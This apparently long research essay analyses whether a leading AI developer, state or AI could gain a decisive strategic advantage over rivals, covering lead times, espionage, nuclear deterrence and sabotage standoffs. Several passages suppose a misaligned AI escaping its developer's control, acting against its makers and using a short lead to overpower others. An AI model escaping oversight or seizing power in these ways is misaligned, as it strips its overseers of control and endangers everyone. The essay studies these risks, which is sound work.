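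The group published many calculations but included only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. After ten months, the team had only a few poor microscope images of the diamond surface. Without good images, it could not have checked whether an atom was in the right place. The team switched to silicon, which is easier to work with. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon atoms on diamond.

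titotal thinks that theorists easily miss practical problems like this one. The post guesses that nanofactories will take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. An AI can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, but in a laboratory someone still has to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. An AI might automate all this with robots, but it would first have to get the robots built.

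Accurate simulations would let an AI skip many experiments. In an online debate, the head of a company working on nanotechnology argued that this was unrealistic. Exact calculations are feasible only for extremely small systems, and faster approximations can leave out forces that matter a great deal at this scale. Some of these approximations had given very precise predictions that failed in the laboratory. An AI might invent a better approximation, but it would need experiments to test it.

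His opponent imagined 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers with perfect memories, a billion years to think, limited computing power and effectively no useful experiments. The opponent gave them perhaps a 40% chance of developing nanotechnology. The company head gave them no chance, comparing the task to spending a billion years deciding how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. The comparison is too harsh, since scientists already have a lot of data about chemistry and none about the fingers, but it is fair for any fact that nobody has measured. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* argues that most of the missing facts are specific to nanomachines, so an AI could not learn them from unrelated experiments.

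Some of titotal's readers objected that the difficulties humans have had are little evidence about what a superintelligence could do, and that only an argument from physical limits would suffice. Another reader answered that human difficulties are the only detailed evidence anyone has. That seems fair, but Moriarty's experience bears less directly on the MIRI estimate than it may appear to, because the 2017 draft was about nanotechnology comparable to living cells, which exist, rather than about diamond. titotal also considers DNA-based nanotechnology the most promising kind.

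The history of diamond research is a better reason to distrust forecasts made from theory. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. The guesses in the 2017 draft are much more cautious, but they also come from people who had not built the technology.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in a decade even though experiments are slow, because researchers could reuse old data, plan each experiment very carefully and later have robots run them. They also point out that average progress could be very fast even if some fields hardly moved. Fast average progress would do little for a project that needs one particular technology, since advances in mathematics, for example, wouldn't complete the experiments that technology requires. But a project may be able to choose among several technologies and pursue the one that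 needs the least laboratory work.

For nanotechnology, experiments would probably take up well over a tenth of the programme, unless AI were extraordinarily good at avoiding them. If they did, the gap between human-level science and the power to stop rivals would last for years, even if the AI could think without limit. The gap could be much shorter if a decisive technology needs little laboratory work, but nobody has shown that such a technology exists.

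### Whether the order could reverse

An AI might also reach the power to stop rivals before any AI could match a human scientist. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, produced results in one year that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate would have taken laboratories 80 years at their current rate. But AlphaFold can't do most of a biologist's other work.

AlphaFold did not make anyone dominant. It mainly predicts a protein's shape, which is only part of what a drug designer has to know, and it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades working out. If Reed is right that AI gets good at what it can practise, a decisive narrow system is most likely in a field with plenty of data and quick feedback, which makes programming a much better candidate than nanotechnology.

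Soares and Carlsmith discussed whether a system could design decisive nanotechnology without being a general planner. Carlsmith compared such a system to a squirrel, which stores nuts for the winter but doesn't take other precautions that might help it survive. Soares agreed that such a system would be the best known way to save the world if it were possible, but he didn't expect it to be. He argued that a model trained to predict the position of every atom in a large molecule would put most of its effort into atoms irrelevant to the design, and that concentrating on the few that matter is already a kind of planning.

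But he did not think the AI would need every human ability. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gives about even odds that an AI that people successfully used to end the acute risk period would understand how gaining power over humans would affect its plans. A system could lack that understanding and still be brilliant at engineering.

A narrow AI system would still need help to stop every rival. Someone has to find hidden projects, deal with the governments that protect them and keep watch for years afterwards. A government already has spies, diplomats and soldiers for this work, so it might need AI for only one missing capability. An AI acting against its makers would have to do the rest of the work itself or get people to do it. Gaining the power to stop rivals before AI reaches human-level science is therefore much more plausible for a state with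 a narrow AI than for an AI on its own, and the state's rivals would get no warning of it from tests of general scientific ability.

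## Whether a leading developer's head start is long enough

Suppose a company builds the first AI that can do all the work of a good human scientist. It can stop its rivals on its own only if it goes on to build a much stronger AI, makes that AI safe and uses it, all before the nearest rival catches up. In symbols, the condition is

$$g + s + a < L$$

Here $g$ is the time from human-level AI to an AI strong enough to stop rivals, $s$ is any extra time spent on safety, $a$ is the time it takes to act, and $L$ is the lead.

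Whether a six-month lead is long enough depends on how long each step takes, as two invented cases illustrate. In the first, the company needs two months to build the stronger AI, one month for safety work and two months to act, so it finishes in five months with one to spare. In the second, building the stronger AI takes 18 months because laboratory work is slow, and safety work and action take six months each. The company would need 30 months, and its rival would have human-level AI for the last 24 of them.

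The condition is stricter than some plans require, because it assumes the leader must finish before anyone else has human-level AI. If a rival's human-level AI did little harm at first, the leader would have until the rival also built the stronger kind. A rival on the same path would need $g$ months for that too, so $g$ would cancel out, leaving the condition $s + a < L$. The second case would still fail, because safety work and action take 12 months. But a company that needed 18 months of development, two of safety work and two of action would now succeed. By the time it finished, though, its rival would be only two months from having an equally strong AI. Such a rival could probably resist much better than one with no AGI at all, so the action might take far longer than two months.

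### Why the speed of takeoff matters

Bostrom looked at past technology races and found that leading projects were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. According to Katja Grace's summary of his chapter, he expected a faster takeoff to widen the gap between projects. A project that is a few months ahead would finish a week-long takeoff before anyone else started, while a takeoff lasting decades would have many projects going through it at the same time.

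Takeoffs that last months or years are harder to judge, because a second project may start before the first has finished. Bostrom thought the first might still end up decisively ahead. Suppose that capability could be measured by a single number that doubles every $d$ months, and that both projects follow the same curve $L$ months apart. The leader is then always ahead by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}$$

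A developer with a six-month lead is 64 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every month, but only about 1.4 times as capable if it doubles every year. If progress accelerates, the doubling time shrinks and the same six-month lead gives the developer a larger and larger advantage in capability.

This picture assumes that the leader's progress comes mostly from its own work. Grace pointed out that until the crossover, the point at which AI takes over most of the work of improving itself, most improvement comes from the rest of the world, which should therefore be improving about as fast. She also quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who in nine years as an AI researcher never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. If he is right, a leader is unlikely to leap ahead through one secret insight.

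Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord expected slow takeoffs to disrupt the existing balance of power less, at least in the short term, and to leave more time for safety work. They recommended pushing towards a slow takeoff but aiming most current safety research at fast ones, where less work would otherwise get done. In a slow takeoff, however, rivals get the extra time too, so a leader that spends it on safety does not extend its lead over a rival that spends it on making its AI stronger.

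Thomas Larsen considers "fast" and "slow" takeoff very unclear concepts, and they don't help much in judging whether a lead is long enough. If a developer takes 18 months to get from human-level AI to a system that gives it a decisive strategic advantage, that is fast if its nearest rival is five years behind but slow if the rival is six months behind.

### How a lead shrinks

The leader starts with a six-month lead in these examples, but theft could erase it. In the five-month case, the company has its stronger AI after two months and has finished making it safe by the end of the third. If a rival copied the model then, the rival would have an equally strong AI two months before the company expected to finish.

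AI companies probably cannot prevent espionage by a well-resourced state. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a five-level security scale on which only the top level can stop such a state's highest-priority operations. Most observers put AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to raise them to four or five. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at the big AI laboratories assume Chinese intelligence has already penetrated their companies.

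Stealing the leader's model would not always erase its lead. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. Bostrom thought that a project that could closely monitor the leader might still need months to switch to the leader's approach. One of Grace's readers asked why such a project couldn't run the leader's code, and another replied that the code might depend on particular hardware and that the project might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing. These delays seem shorter for a finished AI model than for a bomb, since the thief doesn't have to build a plutonium factory, but the thief still needs enough chips and skill to run the model and improve it.

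Rivals can also imitate a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers, which it can collect as a paying customer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. If imitation cut the rival's six months to four, the five-month plan would fail.

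A rival may also speed up, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a leader's own racing makes this more likely. A rival that doubled its pace would do six months of work in three. Racing also leaves less time for safety work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it, so they learn less from it about how to make the next one safe.

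The leader could also lose its head start to sabotage or a military attack by a rival state. Its own government might seize the project. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to be seized by its government than to get away with stealing the world's resources. A seizure would change who held the lead but might not help foreign rivals.

### Kokotajlo's argument about slow takeoff

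In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a slow takeoff, which he pictured as something like the Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. He later restated the argument and explained what was wrong with it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

Kokotajlo thought that for much of history, a 30-year technological lead would not have been enough to take over the world, but that it plausibly was during and after the Industrial Revolution. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, he reasoned, the necessary lead would shrink in proportion, to between 0.3 and 3 years. Technology companies often have leads of that length today, so a project that kept such a lead for a few years into the takeoff could have a decisive strategic advantage.

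He had several reasons to think a project could keep its lead. Only that project could use the discoveries it kept secret. Being known as the leader would attract talent and investment, and more users would provide more data. Large companies also often lobby for regulations that keep competitors out. Britain's discoveries leaked during the Industrial Revolution, but spies then had a whole economy to steal from and decades to do it. A single company would have to keep its secrets for only a few years.

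A company that keeps its best technology secret instead of selling it earns less and may fall behind companies that sell theirs. Grace doubted that selling or keeping the technology secret would be much of a strategic choice, since one option would probably be obviously better at the time. She suggested that a lone inventor of writing should not have kept it secret in the hope of seizing power, although writing might have looked like a good way to speed up further inventions.

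Kokotajlo found a different mistake, which he believed none of his critics had noticed. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the world produces 100 important ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone then starts to work ten times as fast, the same 300 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. Kokotajlo estimated that the leader would need a three-year lead for a DSA at that speed, which would now take 3,000 secret ideas.

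He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating on a highway on-ramp. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the time gap remains three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars and providing 90% of their acceleration. The distance between them then grows slightly, while the time gap shrinks dramatically. Under these conditions, keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

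One reader replied that the original claim still held, since a slow takeoff could still lead to a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo agreed that it could, but thought his main argument now supported almost the opposite conclusion. Another reader suggested that leaks and spying depend on people, so they might not speed up as much as AI research does, which would make it easier to build up a large stock of secrets. Kokotajlo thought this would help the leader but didn't know whether it would be enough.

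The correction seems right. A large private share of progress helps a leader more than fast general progress that everyone shares. Kokotajlo guessed that a company would probably get a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. An AI company could reach that share without employing 30% of the world's researchers if its own unreleased AI did most of its research.

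The size of the leader also matters. Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that it would need less and less time to do so as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight the US government if it could use advanced technology to help take over the government from within, through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery". The company would still have to deal with other countries, but it would have a superpower's resources for doing so.

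### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

Kokotajlo's cars keep a constant gap in time. Sytsma's RAND study of decisive economic advantage examines when a gap would grow or close by itself. Its model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, extent of AI deployment, hardware and, in some versions, other capital. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then fades, and the model covers 20 years.

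In the simplest version, hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly. Once the head start has faded, the technology gap $x$ and the deployment gap $z$ change as follows:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda_x x + \beta z \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

The number $\lambda_x$ describes how the technology gap changes by itself. It is negative if knowledge spreads to the follower and positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI. With no other influences, a value of −0.14 would halve the gap about every five years. The number $\lambda_z$ describes how the deployment gap changes by itself, and it is always negative in the model. The other two numbers link the gaps, with $\beta$ measuring how much a country learns by using AI widely and $\rho$ measuring how strongly better AI leads to wider use.

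If $\lambda_x$ is negative, the lead grows when $\beta\rho$ is larger than $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ and shrinks when it is smaller. In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps would shrink quickly on their own, at a rate of −0.2, but the links between them, $\beta$ and $\rho$, are both 0.9. The lead grows because 0.81 is much larger than 0.04. In another example, AI progress stalls. The gaps shrink at −0.25 and the links are only 0.05 and 0.1, so the follower catches up because 0.005 is much smaller than 0.0625. If $\lambda_x$ is positive, the lead grows whatever the links are.

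A hardware shortage limits deployment, but it does not necessarily help the follower. The leader can spend its higher income on more chips and data centres, learn more from using them, and increase its income further.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The table gives the percentage of simulations in which the gap tends to close and the percentage in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

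| Head start | Gap closes (fast investment) | 100-fold gap (fast investment) | Gap closes (slow investment) | 100-fold gap (slow investment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | 20.2 | 52.8 | 22.2 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | 20.6 | 56.6 | 20.0 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | 21.6 | 62.0 | 20.2 | 58.4 |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely but hardly changes how often the follower catches up. In the remaining simulations the gap grows too slowly to reach 100-fold, and after 20 years the leader is on average only about 30% richer.

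These percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so in about five-eighths of the simulations better AI helped to build better AI, which was bound to make the lead grow. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had this feedback. Anyone who thinks such feedback is unlikely should expect far fewer extreme outcomes. The other 82 simulations show that a lead can become overwhelming through investment and deployment alone.

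The follower's chances of recovery also depended on whether technology was self-improving. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed its research once the leader was five times as rich. In its strongest form, this policy prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without self-improving technology, but only 12% of cases with it.

The model gives little evidence on whether a six-month lead is enough to stop rivals. Even with self-improving AI, simulations that reached a 100-fold income gap took about ten years on average to do so. Sytsma also stresses that economic dominance doesn't by itself let the leader coerce anyone, since a much poorer country could still have its own AGI and its own weapons. The model leaves out alignment failures, so the leader never has to slow down for safety. Its most useful result for the lead-time condition is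 that $L$ can grow or shrink over time.

### Rivals that are only slightly behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first gives a country a decisive strategic advantage. They imagine AI capability as a series of numbered levels. A country with a level 30 AI might be able to dominate countries at level 15, but might not be able to dominate one at level 29. If so, no particular level is decisive, and the head start a leader needs depends on how strong its rivals have become when it acts.

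In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that a rival only has to resist the leader, which usually takes less time than learning to dominate. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but nobody had a working bomb until 1945. Competitors who know the same science can use a delay like that to look for a defence. Wu also points out that the leader can't disable competitors it doesn't know about.

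Turning better AI into military power may also take a long time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies as evidence that a quick conversion is unlikely. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones. A country with an excellent drone design would still have to build a million drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

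The strength of this argument depends on what "slightly behind" means. If capability doubles once a year, a rival six months behind has AI nearly as good as the leader's, but if it doubles every month, the rival's AI is far worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an intelligence explosion could produce a large difference in capability, but they argue that it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

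That is a good reason for a government not to race, but a weaker reason to think that nobody would reach the prevention threshold, because the AI itself might reach it. An AI that had escaped its developer's control would not need to wait for safety work, so $s$ would be zero. A six-month lead could therefore be long enough for a misaligned AI even if it were too short for the careful company that built it.

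### How far apart developers are in late 2026

Public tests suggest that the leading companies are very close. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI must work out the goal of an unfamiliar environment. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, from the same month, he quoted a score of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The best models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, so the top score has risen by about ten points a month on average. By this crude measure, OpenAI was about a month behind. But OpenAI's model scored 100% with software adapted to it, so it isn't clear which company was ahead.

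The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. Amazon released Ergo, an American open-weight model, on December 1, 2026. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests. Converting the 20-point gap between Ergo and Claude into months would require knowing how quickly scores on Amazon's test are rising.

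The gap between the top companies determines how long a leader has before its first rival catches up. How far open-weight models lag behind is a better guide to how long it has before almost anyone can run a similar model. Even a leader that reached an agreement with its two closest competitors might have only months before it had to deal with everyone else.

Public scores could understate the real leads, because the leading companies have stronger models they have not released, or overstate them, because a rival may have an unreleased model too. A company that leads on a reasoning test also may not lead in the skills it would need to stop others. Still, nothing in these results suggests that any developer is years ahead. If leads stay this short, a company could reach the prevention threshold alone only if the later steps took weeks or months, or if its own AI began to widen its lead.

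### Whether AI is already widening the lead

AI could lengthen a leading developer's head start if it sped up research inside that company much more than elsewhere. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

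If Claude instantly did the 26% of the work that it leads, and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, since $1/(1-0.26) \approx 1.35$. The real speed-up could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, if Claude does useful work that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude's share rose from under 1% in six months, and that rise is more striking than the level. At 90%, the same calculation would give a tenfold speed-up.

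Google DeepMind's evidence at first seems to point the other way. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

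A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless a lot changed in a few weeks or he was counting help that the index did not capture. His interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but it is more recent.

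Even a clear speed-up would not necessarily lengthen anyone's lead. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all benefit about equally, a one-month lead remains a one-month lead, as in Kokotajlo's car analogy, but it becomes more valuable because each month contains more progress. To lengthen its lead, a company would need AI that was much better at research than its rivals' AI, and would have to keep it to itself.

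### What it costs a leader to slow down

AI companies have begun to set aside time for safety. In August 2026 OpenAI gave details of a two-week pause in training after the hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (Kahn, 2026). By early September Anthropic had also temporarily changed its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

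Anthropic went further in November 2026, when Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

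A six-week training delay is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead and longer than a one-month lead. However, a company may lose much less of its lead than that, because it can keep improving its methods while it waits and then train a better model than it would have. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

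If a six-week delay sets Anthropic back only a few days, other developers can make similar delays without giving up much of a lead. But a delay that barely postpones dangerous capabilities also adds little time for alignment research overall, although Anthropic could still use the six weeks to fix problems in this model. The estimate also doesn't measure how Anthropic's position changes relative to its rivals. If another company would have reached dangerous capabilities first, Anthropic's delay would hardly affect when they arrive, even if it set Anthropic back the full six weeks.

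A joint pause would avoid most of this problem, because the leader could spend time on safety while its rivals also waited. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic has proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. The company said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down. Its rivals may share his doubt, so they would need a way to check how Anthropic was using its chips before they stopped using their own.

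## Whether AI could overcome states with nuclear weapons

Even a developer with a long lead might be unable to defeat a nuclear-armed state without suffering unbearable losses, because that state could lose every battle and still destroy its enemy's cities. A government that wanted to shut down such a state's AGI projects by force would first have to deal with that threat. This makes nuclear deterrence the hardest test of a decisive strategic advantage.

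### Why stopping nearly every weapon may not be enough

In principle, the holder could leave its rival unable to retaliate by disabling most of the rival's weapons before launch and intercepting the rest. It could also try to make retaliation irrational, perhaps by offering terms the rival's leaders could accept and threatening to destroy their country if they fired. But the leaders might fire anyway. Deterrence has always relied on that chance, because a country that has already lost a war gains little by firing its remaining missiles.

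Suppose the rival has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one. On average, three get through. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all 300 is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

To have a 90% chance of stopping every weapon, the attacker would need a success rate of more than 99.96% per weapon, if the outcomes were independent. They would not be, because a method that found one hidden submarine might find them all, so the attack might succeed completely or fail badly. But nobody can rehearse on the real arsenal, so the attacker would learn how well its method worked only after starting a nuclear war.

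Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of military advantage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecked their infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrent would survive. A "strategic monopoly" would let it overcome the deterrent too. They note that the United States spent heavily during the Cold War on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to intercept nuclear missiles, but never achieved an impermeable defence.

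The winner's losses also matter. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, distinguishes a DSA, which leaves its holder almost no chance of failing, from an "overwhelming strategic advantage", which lets the holder succeed with almost no losses. A government with only a DSA might win but lose several cities.

Nuclear deterrence works only against an actor with something to lose. A misaligned AI might not care whether cities were destroyed, although it would need power stations and data centres until it could replace them. Nuclear weapons are therefore probably a better safeguard against a government seeking dominance than against an AI that has escaped its developers' control.

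### The argument from the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. His main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the outcome to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors.

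Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a developer would need a lead of two or three years to be 20 to 30 years ahead in weapons. A six-month lead would equal about five years of normal progress, far less than the coalition had. He thinks a lead of months could still be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, because one side might have vastly superhuman AI while the other had only human-level AI.

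Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war shows only what a technological lead can do in a conventional conflict. Aschenbrenner extends the argument to nuclear powers by suggesting that better sensors could locate submarines and mobile launchers, that tiny drones could sabotage weapons before launch, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. As evidence for missile defence, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99% of 300 missiles. The same rate against nuclear missiles would let three through, which few people would consider a successful defence.

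A short lead also leaves little time to build factories. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth of tens of percent a year is plausible. At 30% a year, an economy would be about 14 times as large after a decade, but only 1.7 times as large after two years. Weapons production could grow faster than the rest of the economy, and a government could divert other industries to support it. Even so, building thousands of interceptors per missile seems much more realistic with a ten-year lead than with a two-year lead.

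### The case that deterrence would hold

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) expects the first country with AGI to gain real military advantages, but much smaller ones than Aschenbrenner describes. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and a single hit could do intolerable damage.

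Aschenbrenner would reply that AI will reverse the first two conditions. It might, but a state that feared better sensors could build more weapons, move them more often or add decoys, none of which requires superintelligence. The third condition has little to do with technology, so the attacker would still need near-perfect results.

Weisiger also doubts that greater intelligence wins wars easily, because opponents learn to be unpredictable. Even the cleverest rock-paper-scissors player can expect to win only a third of the time against someone who chooses at random. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had recognised the deception sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AGI might have identified the German plan as the best available, but the plan would still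 have been risky.

Weisiger thinks AGI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin in cyberattacks. But Russia has not disabled Ukrainian society with cyberattacks, despite having every reason to use its full abilities. States can also physically disconnect critical systems from outside networks, and Weisiger says an AGI would have no reliable way around this. That seems a little too confident, since the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian nuclear equipment that was not connected to the internet. However, disrupting one facility is much easier than disabling a whole arsenal at once.

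New weapons also lose some of their advantage once opponents adapt. As drones became more important in Ukraine, both sides invested in jamming equipment and simple nets. Weisiger expects an army run by AGI to lose equipment quickly against a strong opponent, so how fast factories could replace the equipment would limit what the army could do.

Military strength does not always produce the political result a country wants. The United States had ample force in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose its preferred form of government. Weisiger thinks even a country with a reliable nuclear monopoly might struggle to win everyday disputes, and the American monopoly of 1945–49 fits this view. AI propaganda might backfire if people came to suspect that any message favouring the enemy was machine-made. These political limits matter more for world domination than for the prevention threshold, which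 does not require governing another country's people.

Weisiger's case is convincing for leads of a few months, because the attacker would have little time to build anything and the defender would have AI nearly as good. It is weaker for a lead of many years, during which the leader could rebuild its whole military. The leads visible in late 2026 are short, so nuclear deterrence would probably survive unless one developer's AI very quickly became much more capable than the others.

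### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A government might act before it knows whether its nuclear deterrent would survive advances in AI. If China's leaders thought there was even a 20% chance that American AI would soon make their missiles useless, they would have a strong reason to act while the missiles still worked. There is a precedent in the early 1960s, when, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb.

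Hendrycks and colleagues argue that fear of sabotage will keep any state from racing to superintelligence alone. If the leading state lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate its rivals. The rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project in either case. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The rivals' methods would range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

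Protecting an AI project against sabotage by rivals would be hard. "Superintelligence Strategy" estimates that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. The paper concludes that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

Delaney restates the argument as three premises, with the United States in the lead and China threatening sabotage:

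1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months.
3. If China does this, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney gives the first premise a probability of about 70%. It requires AI to improve slowly enough for China to notice in time, but fast enough for the United States to gain a DSA. Many influential people in China also doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so its government might misjudge the progress it saw. China would have less to fear from American superintelligence if it trusted its nuclear missiles to survive, though it would still have reason to fear a misaligned AI that no government controlled.

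The second premise is assigned a probability of about 60%. China would value its survival as an independent power above almost anything else, but an attack on American soil could start the war it wanted to avoid. China might prefer to steal the leading models and catch up. It would also have no obvious moment to act, since the United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time. Delaney replies that ambiguous limits can still deter, as they do when Russian aircraft approach NATO airspace, and that a series of small attacks could show where China's limits lie.

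Delaney also gives the third premise about 60%. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and China might offer to restrain its own AI in return. On the other hand, the government might think China was bluffing, or leaders who saw retreat as weakness might prevail. Multiplying the three figures gives

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25$$

Delaney's figures are guesses, and the premises are not independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. But the calculation is a useful check on the claim that MAIM is already the default, because someone could find every premise more likely than not and still expect the whole argument to fail.

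A separate question is whether MAIM would be desirable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each kind of sabotage means, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Delaney adds that anyone who favours MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of security, because rivals who can't spy or hack may resort to missiles. But weaker security would also help thieves steal the models.

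If MAIM works, a state with weaker AI can hold back one with stronger AI, so stopping a rival may not require AGI. But to turn a six-month delay into permanent prevention, the weaker state would have to keep attacking successfully or use the threat of attack to secure an agreement.

### Why racing may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing to superintelligence rests on assumptions that imply racing is a mistake. These assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. If so, the leader would face three dangers in turn.

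The first risk of a race to superintelligence is war, because a nuclear-armed rival would see the leader's project as a threat to its existence. The leader could avoid war if the rival did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the rival would not be racing either. The leader could try to hide the project, but the data centres, power supply and researchers would be hard to conceal. The remaining way to avoid war is for the rival to believe it could win the race, but then the race would be too close for the leader to spend time on safety. Stolen research would help the rival keep up, but preventing the theft would give the rival more reason to attack.

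The leader might then lose control of its AI. This would be most dangerous with an AI that could defeat the world's armies, and the sudden leap in ability that made it decisive would leave little time to test it. If the leader kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have as large an advantage over their own country as over its enemies, and they could use it to overthrow a democracy that the state had joined the race to protect.

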